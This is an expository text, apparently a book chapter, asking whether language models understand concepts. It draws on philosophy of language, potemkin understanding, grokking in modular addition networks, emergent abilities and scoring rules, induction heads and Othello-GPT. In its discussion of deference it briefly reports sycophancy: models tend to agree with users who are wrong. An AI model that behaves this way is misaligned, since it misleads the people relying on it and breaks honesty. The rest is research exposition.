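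Burge then imagined the same man, with the same aches and history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider class of complaints, including the one in his thigh. There his belief would be true, but it would not be about arthritis in our sense. So what he thinks depends partly on how the experts around him use the word. Critics reply that the man in the original case believes something about the word "arthritis" and has only a muddled idea of the disease.

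The psychologist Keil (2003) similarly argued that laypeople can manage with sketchy explanations because others know the details. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), he added that professional scientists may not be so different, and that science succeeds partly because they learn to build on understanding they lack.

Could a language model have concepts on the same terms? It can say far more about elms than Putnam could, and it learned the word from text that included botanists' work, so its use of "elm" has some connection with people who can identify the trees. Its response to correction is less like the patient's. He accepts the correction because he thinks the doctor knows about diseases, and he might not have accepted it from his barber. Language models often accept corrections too, but they also tend to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A correction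 also has no effect on the next conversation unless someone stores it or retrains the model.

Whether a model can defer to experts depends on whether deference requires an intention to use words as they do. Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that machines have no intentions, would say that a model cannot defer to anyone. Someone who thinks a reliable tendency to follow expert usage is enough could accept that a model defers if it distinguishes good corrections from bad ones. Even then, deference would not improve the model's understanding, just as it let Putnam talk about elms without improving his very limited understanding of them.

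### When a correct definition is not enough

Teachers and examiners detect partial understanding by asking a few well-chosen questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works for people only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A haiku, for example, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes that the middle line has eight will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one question is enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

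To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function, f. For each relevant piece of text, x, such as a definition or a poem, f gives 1 if the text is valid according to that interpretation and 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone, S, is a smallest set of questions that no human misunderstanding would get entirely right. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages of the legend about Prince Potemkin, if

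f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The model passes a test that would convince us a person understood the concept, but it still has the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

That condition is stricter than necessary for the argument. If a model misjudged haiku in a way no person would, but also defined haiku wrongly as a result, the exam would still detect the misunderstanding. Alien misunderstandings make the exam invalid only if they leave the keystone answers correct, as they would if a model defined haiku perfectly and miscounted syllables only in poems about snow. Only testing can show whether models have misunderstandings like that.

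Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used a definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples were genuine, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. Guessing would be right half the time on the yes-or-no judging questions, so the researchers doubled the judging error rate to make guessing count as 1. The models actually misjudged about 27 per cent of the examples.

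GPT-4o once correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then failed to supply a rhyme where the scheme required one, though when asked it recognised that the words did not rhyme. To see how common such conflicts are, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept and later judge their own work. GPT-4o's judgements conflicted with its earlier answers about 32 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before it answers, the figure was below 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, another model of that type, was almost as consistent but still failed at about half of the editing tasks, which shows that a model can be consistent with itself and still fail to apply a concept.

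### Would people have passed?

No group of people took the same test. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the tasks were not too hard for people, and give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. But they chose those examples to illustrate the point, so the examples don't show how often people would fail. Some tasks were hard. In game theory, a model might have to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated number and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Gemini 2.0 failed every game-theory task that required it to construct an example, but only 18 per cent of such tasks on psychological biases. Such a large difference suggests that the extra constraints were auxiliary factors that caused some of the failures.

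Mancoridis and colleagues also considered the objection that a single definition is too little to test. In a simulation, they required a model to judge several examples correctly as well, and found that this only modestly improved its chances of getting ten further questions right. But ten is a hard standard, since someone who is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent answers, gets ten in a row only about 35 per cent of the time.

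The human evidence also casts doubt on the assumption that a person who passes the keystone has the concept right everywhere. Ferreira's listeners made errors on 18.5 per cent of passive sentences, though many of them could surely have explained what a passive is. They usually had two candidates for the biter, so doubling the error rate, as Mancoridis and colleagues do, gives 0.37. The tasks are too different to show that people did better than the models. Even GPT-4o's failed rhyme has a rough human parallel in Lawson's accident with the weight belts, in which she had the relevant knowledge, acted against it and recognised the mistake afterwards.

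The same experiments, however, support Mancoridis and colleagues' claim that human errors follow patterns. People who misdraw a bicycle usually put the chain around both wheels, and people who misread a passive usually choose the more plausible event. The fact that people make mistakes does not show that a model's mistakes have the same causes. Many of Lawson's participants could ride a bicycle but not explain how it works, whereas the models could explain concepts that they could not reliably use. The second pattern also occurs in people, as in Wilkenfeld's fellow student who memorised a proof, but nobody has shown that it is as common in people or arises in the same way.

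A shallow explanation, an occasional absurd error or a reliance on experts is not enough to show that a model understands nothing, because by that standard most people would understand nothing about bicycles. To show that a model's partial understanding is like ours, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions and compare which ones each got wrong. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are much weaker than those of 2026, so their failure rates may not hold for current systems.

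## Modular addition: a network that moves from memorising to a rule

Some small neural networks first memorise their training examples and then, after much more training on the same examples, begin to answer unseen ones correctly. Researchers have analysed the inner workings of one such network and worked out what rule it learned and when, which makes it an unusually clear case of competence developing in a machine.

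### A late jump

The task is arithmetic on a circle. Eight hours after nine o'clock it is five o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 9 + 8 = 5 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of a table for an operation like this one, then tested them on the missing entries. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and its accuracy on them became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000.

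Most engineers would have stopped the run long before that. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that one researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. Power and colleagues called the effect grokking, after the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for an alien form of deep understanding.

Long training does not always produce a late jump in accuracy on unseen equations. With x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), the networks only memorised, even when they trained on 95 per cent of the table. With easier operations and plenty of examples, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose at about the same time.

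### Adding by rotation

An accuracy curve shows when a network began to generalise but not what it had learned. To find that out, Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They used a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind language models. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and soon got all of these right. Its accuracy on the other 8,940 or so stayed low until it had gone through the training examples about 10,000 times, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

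A person would add 55 and 71 to get 126, then subtract 113 to get 13. The network uses rotation instead. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, they are 360° / 113 ≈ 3.19° apart, which puts 55 at 175.2° and 71 at 226.2°. These angles add up to 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. A full turn leads back to the same place, so the network doesn't have to subtract 113.

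The network handles each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It first converts the two numbers, a and b, into these coordinates. Its middle layers then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the angle between one number and the next, 3.19° in the example. Finally, the network gives every candidate answer, c, a score:

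cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer scores 1, which is the maximum, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

One circle is not enough, because the best scores are too close together. The neighbouring answer, 14, is only 3.19° away from 13 and scores cos 3.19° = 0.998, so a slight inaccuracy could make it score higher than 13. A second circle can separate them if each number is placed 30 places further round than the one before, so that w = 30 × 3.19° ≈ 95.6°. This number of places is the circle's frequency. At frequency 30, 13 still scores 1, but 14 scores about −0.10. Other wrong answers score almost as high as 13 on this circle, such as 62, which scores 0.998 there but only −0.91 at frequency 1.

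The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. The correct answer does well at all of them, while a wrong answer that does well at one usually does badly at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores for 55 + 71 come out as follows:

| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
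| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, 21 would be almost as good an answer as 13, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one place short of a full circle. Adding frequency 35 rules out 21.

A mathematical description might fit a network's answers without describing how the network produces them. Nanda and colleagues tested their description by ablation, which means removing a component and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised its error significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered its error by 70 per cent. So the network depends on these frequencies, and the rest of its output slightly harms its performance.

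### What happened before the jump

Nanda and colleagues then ran the same ablations on the network at earlier points in training. In one, they removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the training examples, which shows how well the network could do without the rule. In the other, they kept only the five frequencies, which shows how well the rule worked by itself.

The two measures divide the training into three phases. During memorisation, up to about pass 1,400, the network learned to answer the training examples without needing the five frequencies. During circuit formation, from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the error on seen and unseen pairs hardly changed, but the network came to rely on the five frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised, and the rule by itself improved. During cleanup, up to about pass 14,000, the memorised material faded and the error on unseen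 pairs suddenly dropped.

The jump came late because the rule and the memorised material both contributed to every answer. For a pair outside the training set, the memorised material added only noise, which at first drowned out the rule. Part-way through training, the network did better on unseen pairs if the researchers kept only the five frequencies.

Dr Benchmark, who counts test performance as at least part of understanding, would say that the network came to understand modular addition quite suddenly, around pass 10,000. Dr Decode, who cares about what happens inside the network, would say that its understanding had been growing since about pass 1,400. Both could accept all the measurements. A practical drawback of Dr Decode's view is that researchers usually have to analyse the finished network before they know what to look for in earlier versions, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*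 (2026) points out. Nanda and colleagues also could not have used their measures to predict when the jump would come.

### Why the network stops memorising

Training removed the memorised answers, even though they were correct, mainly because of weight decay. This is a common technique in which the training algorithm shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Nanda and colleagues used settings that shrank each weight by 0.1 per cent per pass. A weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough to offset this shrinkage.

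Memorising requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the rule requires weights of the same size however many examples there are. With enough examples, the rule can therefore produce the same answers with smaller weights. Once the rule is working, the memorised material no longer reduces the error much, and weight decay gradually removes it.

This explanation fits what happened when Nanda and colleagues varied the number of examples. Networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs generalised straight away, while those trained on only 10 or 20 per cent had still not generalised after 40,000 passes. Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed the idea that a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and derived two predictions from it. The first is that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. The second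 is that for some amounts of data, a network should end up generalising only partly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that experiments confirmed both.

Grokking may have causes other than weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or a substitute, such as randomly switching off neurons during training. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues speculate that in cases like this, instabilities in the training algorithm can have a similar effect. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) relate grokking to the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in tasks like modular addition.

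A late jump can also happen in models simpler than a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Hardly anyone would say that a fitted line has come to understand its data, so the name "grokking" overstates what the jump shows. The case for understanding in the modular addition network has to rest on the rule that researchers found inside it.

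### Clocks and pizzas

Training can also produce a different rule. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two types of network on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used rotation, a method they call the Clock. A version with fixed attention used another method, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it uses the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9, so it is on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 (mod 12), and in general each line corresponds to one sum. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8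 have different sums, but both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock.

Like the Clock network, the Pizza network uses several circles to make up for the weakness of a single one, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of answers right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. Its errors depended on how far apart the two numbers were, whereas the Clock network's did not.

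As with the two bookkeepers, the networks' errors show that they use different methods. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither method, and some that switched from one to the other after small changes in design. Even on a task this simple, knowing that a network has generalised is not enough to tell which rule it has learned.

### Does the network understand modular addition?

If the target is addition modulo 113, the network's breadth is complete, since it can answer practically every question. But there are only 12,769 questions, and a table could hold all the answers. Unlike a table, the network derived about 8,940 of the answers from the other 3,830, using a compact rule. Wilkenfeld ties understanding to compression, so on his account this is what we should look for, although he was writing about people. Beckmann and Queloz count the discovery of a compact circuit that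 connects memorised facts as "principled understanding", the highest of their three tiers.

However, the new cases were similar to the training cases. The network had trained on each number in dozens of other pairs, so it only had to fill gaps in a table it had already learned well. Its input cannot represent 55 + 114 or the sum of three numbers, so its robustness outside that small table is undefined rather than poor. Someone who understands clock arithmetic can apply the same idea to days of the week, but the network would have to train again from the start, and with some amounts of data it would only memorise.

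It is also unclear whether the network understands addition in particular. Power and colleagues point out that, when the symbols are arbitrary, addition modulo 96 is the same task as multiplication modulo 97 without zero. The same is true of addition modulo 4 and multiplication modulo 5 without zero. Modulo 5, the first four powers of 2, starting with 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 4 by 3, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, which gives 5 = 1 (mod 4). The answer is therefore 2¹ = 2, which matches 4 × 3 = 12 = 2 (mod 5). With arbitrary symbols, the training examples could be the same for both operations, so they would not show which one the network was learning.

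Anyone who thinks that understanding requires a connection to the thing understood could conclude that the network understands nothing about numbers. A mathematician might reply that the pattern the two tables share is what matters, and that the network has captured it. That reply seems right but incomplete. The network has a real but extremely narrow grasp of one structure, and it uses a method that few people would use for a sum. Searle would still say that it understands nothing, and nothing that Nanda and colleagues found would require him to change his mind.

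### Does grokking happen in language models?

The arithmetic network went through the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas a language model goes through a very large body of text roughly once. The language model therefore has much less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a model with seven billion weights whose developers published copies from different stages of training. They concluded that grokking occurs in smaller, local versions rather than as a single late jump across all the data. Groups of training passages reached a stable low error at different times, and the model's scores on related test questions improved later. In between, the model processed similar passages in increasingly similar ways. These changes correlated strongly with the test scores,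 but the comparison used at most ten copies of the model.

The word "memorise" is also doubtful here. Li and colleagues counted a passage as memorised once the model predicted it well and continued to do so. With a single pass through the data, a model may predict a passage well even before training on it. They acknowledge this and say earlier researchers might have called it generalisation. If so, some of the measured delay may be between an easier kind of generalisation and a harder one.

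Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues gave the model extra training before each test and did not compare seen with unseen examples. Muckatira and colleagues made that comparison for grammar, in much smaller models of 35 to 130 million weights. Each test item was a pair of sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The researchers split the items by whether the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had occurred word for word in the training text.

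For five types of grammatical contrast, the models generally reached 80 per cent accuracy on the seen phrases before the unseen ones. In the 60-million-weight model, the delay was 100 to 900 training steps. Random divisions of the same items rarely produced such a long delay. But the seen phrases probably contained more common words, which could make them easier for reasons unrelated to memorising, and the comparison with random divisions does not rule this out. A sixth type met the researchers' initial criteria but showed no delay, and they left it out of the main analysis.

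A delay of a few hundred steps is also much shorter than the thousandfold delay that Power and colleagues observed. Muckatira and colleagues call it only an analogue of grokking. They found that parts of the attention mechanism began to give more weight to the word that determines the grammar, such as "this" before "sketch". But they did not trace a complete circuit, so it is unknown whether a rule replaced memorised phrases or the models learned the more common phrases first.

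## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow

The modular addition network improved suddenly as it trained longer. Language models have also seemed to improve suddenly as developers made them larger, failing a test completely at one size and passing it at the next. That suggests a model might begin to understand something once it reaches a certain size.

A jump in a test score differs from a sudden change in a model's mechanism, and neither guarantees a sudden change in what the model understands. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in a model, without assuming that its behaviour and internal representations change abruptly or at the same time.

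### The curves of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such abilities were surprising because the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, usually falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computation. The trend is regular enough for engineers to forecast a large model's loss from the losses of small models, but they could not forecast emergent abilities in the same way.

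One of the curves plots scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, even as the computation used to train them grew by several factors of ten. The score jumped at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models followed a similar curve, but their scores did not jump until 68 billion weights.

Failure at one size also did not always mean failure at a larger one. No version of GPT-3 could reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance on this task without a major design change, but only at 540 billion weights. Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 other tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because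 PaLM had better training data.

Wei and colleagues warned that some jumps might come from scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explained most of the jumps, including those on multiple-choice tests. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, whatever happens with the other digits. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

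p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

| Probability that a digit is right | Probability that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When only perfect answers count, it appears that the first model can hardly add and the second usually can, but counting wrong digits shows steady progress. A small test exaggerates the contrast. If p is 0.2, the model gets a whole answer right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

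Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect, because the model gets a mark only if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, a model that raises this probability from 0.30 to 0.49 still scores nothing, but a further rise to 0.51 gets it full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes. When they scored each answer by its number of wrong digits, the sharp rise in arithmetic scores became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of its reported jumps occurred under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. They then created new jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images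 in a row correctly.

The p⁵ calculation is only an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, a model's errors on different digits are not independent. For example, a program that adds two five-digit numbers column by column but never carries would get about 60 per cent of the last five digits right but only about 4 per cent of whole sums, roughly half of what the formula predicts. Counting digits also wouldn't show that all of the program's errors have the same cause. To tell whether a model has learned to carry, an examiner needs to look at which digits are wrong as well as how many.

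Both scoring rules are valid. An accountant needs the whole answer to be right, so the strict score measures what she needs, and the jump in it is real. But the jump is not evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues limited their conclusion to the jumps others had reported, and stated that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

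### A threshold that survives a change of score

Some thresholds remain under smoother scores. Du and colleagues compared models by training loss instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, to test copies from different stages of training.

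Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability a model gave to the right answer and its Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and a perfect model scores 0. Small improvements in the probabilities therefore count even when the model still chooses the wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under this score. In Du and colleagues' results, all three measures began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain value.

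This is good evidence that the threshold does not come from the scoring rule alone. But the threshold only marks where improvement starts, and that improvement could be gradual. It is also unclear what the models had learned by then. To do well on MMLU, a model needs to know the subjects and to answer in the required format, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jumps on this exam to the format. A model might know a lot of chemistry but score at chance because it has not yet learned to connect an answer with its letter. In that case the format is an auxiliary factor, and the threshold is weak evidence of when the model learned chemistry.

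### Luck and size

Zhao and colleagues also found a way that a gradual change can look abrupt under any scoring rule. A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models. Large models are so expensive to train that researchers usually train only one of each size, so their graphs cannot show how much the results depend on the seed.

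Suppose that 10, 40, 70 and 95 per cent of training runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. If a laboratory trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes. Its graph would then show a sudden jump, even though the chance of success rises steadily with size.

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, 200 for each size, each with a different random seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score based on the worst-predicted token in each answer.

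This is a problem for both sides of the earlier debate. If individual networks fall into two distinct groups even under a continuous score, the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation. But many of the networks that failed were large enough to succeed, so the size at which performance jumps in a single series of models is not the size at which the ability becomes possible.

Some abilities do require a network of a minimum size. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, networks with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide the layer was. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that no transformer can solve without a certain number of layers, and presents it as a counterexample to the claim that emergence is a mirage. The counterexample is convincing for that task, but it doesn't show which of the jumps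 reported in 2022 had the same cause.

### Induction heads

The strongest evidence for sudden change inside language models comes from their attention mechanism. Each layer of a transformer has several copies of this mechanism, called attention heads, and each head can draw on different parts of the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied a circuit that uses two heads to continue a pattern (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

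Suppose that the unusual surname "Zabrinski" occurs early in a story and that the model reads it as two tokens, "Zab" and "rinski". When "Zab" occurs again, the circuit makes "rinski" a likely next token. It works in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so the first "rinski" now carries a record that "Zab" came before it.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a token with a record that matches the current one. It finds "rinski" and raises its probability.

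The name does not need to have appeared in the model's training data. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases would not help.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also measures how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which indicates how well it uses what came earlier. In models of many sizes, this ability developed abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss had a visible bump. One-layer models did not go through this change, since the induction circuit needs heads in two different layers. The paper reports that the change did not coincide with any scheduled adjustment to the training.

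When Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement in prediction shifted to match. Disabling heads in small models also gave direct evidence that these heads account for most learning from context. In large models the evidence is mainly correlational, so something else that develops at the same time might be responsible.

Later work on simplified networks supports the causal link. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small network whose behaviour depends on 19 quantities. Three of these together form an induction head, and their growth drives the drop in loss. Training only those three gave very similar results. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) finds that, in a mathematical model, standard attention learns to copy in a sharp jump at about 300 training examples, while a simplified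 "linear" version learns gradually. So the abruptness depends on how the network is built as well as on what it has to learn.

### Attention to grammar

A similar change occurs when BERT, an early Google model, learns English grammar. BERT trains by predicting hidden words in text. In "The bird builds ugly ___", the words grammatically connected to the missing noun, "builds" and "ugly", help to predict it. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in connections like these.

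In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) followed this specialisation through training. Almost all of it appeared within a brief period, as BERT's loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, BERT became much better at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. The order was the same for all three random seeds, and the changes were still sudden when measured with continuous scores.

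To test whether the grammatical skill depended on the specialised heads, Chen and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged attention between grammatically connected words. When they applied the penalty throughout training, the heads did not specialise and BERT never developed the more complex grammatical abilities. This is stronger evidence of dependence than timing alone, but the penalty also made BERT worse at predicting words in general, so its effect was not confined to grammar. When they applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, BERT did better for a while than a model trained normally. They think the early specialisation competes with another useful strategy, which the penalty gave BERT time to learn.

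### New evidence from 2026

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both seeds and mechanisms in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a set of language models with published copies from throughout training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. One task was to complete the second copy of a repeated string. All the models with 160 million weights or more learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

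The score was the probability the model gave to the correct next token, with no pass mark that could have created a jump. This probability stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The copies were usually 1,000 training steps apart, out of 143,000 in total, so "abrupt" here means within that interval.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the last copy of the model from before the leap and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the copy after the leap. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier copy had mainly lacked the right attention patterns and already had much of the rest of what it needed.

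The tasks were simple and the models small by current standards. A model's ability to copy also leapt at different times for different strings, although the heads responsible overlapped much more than chance would predict. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one point in training and learn when to copy at other points.

### Many small jumps and a smooth curve

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain why a language model's overall loss falls smoothly even if it learns individual skills abruptly. This account, which Baherwani and colleagues summarise and support, treats the language model's competence as a large number of separate skills, or quanta, each learned suddenly. The loss is an average over all of them, so many small drops at different times look like one smooth decline.

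A simple version shows how this could work. Suppose that skills differ in how often the model needs them, and that the kth most common skill is needed for a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of all predictions. The first is needed for a half, the second for a sixth, the third for a twelfth, and so on. A model that has learned the n most common skills then still lacks the skill it needs for a share

1/(n + 1)

of its predictions. With nine skills it fails on 10 per cent of them, and with 99 skills on 1 per cent. Learning the hundredth skill is a complete change for anyone who tests that skill, but it reduces the overall failure rate by only about 0.01 percentage points.

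Michaud and colleagues identified one such skill, continuing a numbered list, in the Pythia models, and Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that the models learn it abruptly. A smooth loss curve therefore does not rule out sudden changes inside the model, though a few simple skills are not enough to establish that all of a model's competence divides into such skills.

### From a mechanism to understanding

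Unlike a memorised list of phrases, an induction head can continue a repeated sequence that was not in the training data. This shows a real but shallow grasp of repetition in a text. The head's rule is that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* compares a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after induction heads form, and finds that the later model does worse when a familiar token is followed by a new one. Knowing when a pattern is likely to break would take a deeper grasp of the text.

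Grammar offers a better test, because the same examples can fit two different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The question examples in training fitted both moving the main verb's auxiliary, which is correct in English, and moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", which the second rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn that sing does move?"

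Models with three layers got about 70 per cent of such cases right, and almost none applied either rule consistently. Most models with six layers got every case right, and some got every case wrong. The most common score rose with size, but the larger models that failed had learned a different rule and applied it reliably, rather than learning a weaker version of the English rule. A model that scores 70 per cent may answer more like English speakers than one that scores zero, but it is hard to say which understands more about how questions work.

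Whether a model can come to understand something suddenly depends partly on how broad the thing it is learning is. The rule for forming one kind of question is narrow enough to learn all at once. English has thousands of words and constructions, and if a model learns these at different times, its understanding of English will grow gradually even if it learns each one abruptly.

But understanding also depends on how the pieces are connected, and one new connection can make many of them useful. In Kelp's litmus paper example, a person who already knows all the facts could understand the colour change as soon as they put them together. The specialised heads in BERT may have a similar effect, since several grammatical abilities improved after they formed. To show that understanding grew suddenly in this way, researchers would need to find a single change that improved performance across many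 different, unfamiliar cases at about the same time. Chen and colleagues come closest to this for grammar. The jumps reported in 2022 lack comparable evidence, because test scores for finished models of different sizes cannot show what changed inside them.

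## Othello boards, street maps and orbits: internal models that are partly right

A network needs only one narrow rule to continue a repeated name or form a question. A bolder claim is that a network can learn a model of a whole situation, such as the position on a game board, just by predicting what comes next. Researchers call an internal representation a world model if it preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides the system's behaviour. Networks trained on Othello games, routes through Manhattan or planetary orbits all predict very well, but the evidence that they have world models is much stronger for some than for others.

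### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Players take turns adding a disc of their own colour. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its current colour depends on the whole history of the game.

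In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The input included no rules, no picture of the board and no indication of which squares were neighbours. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. In new games, the first version's preferred move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

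To test whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that used only three of Othello's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on sequences it had not trained on.

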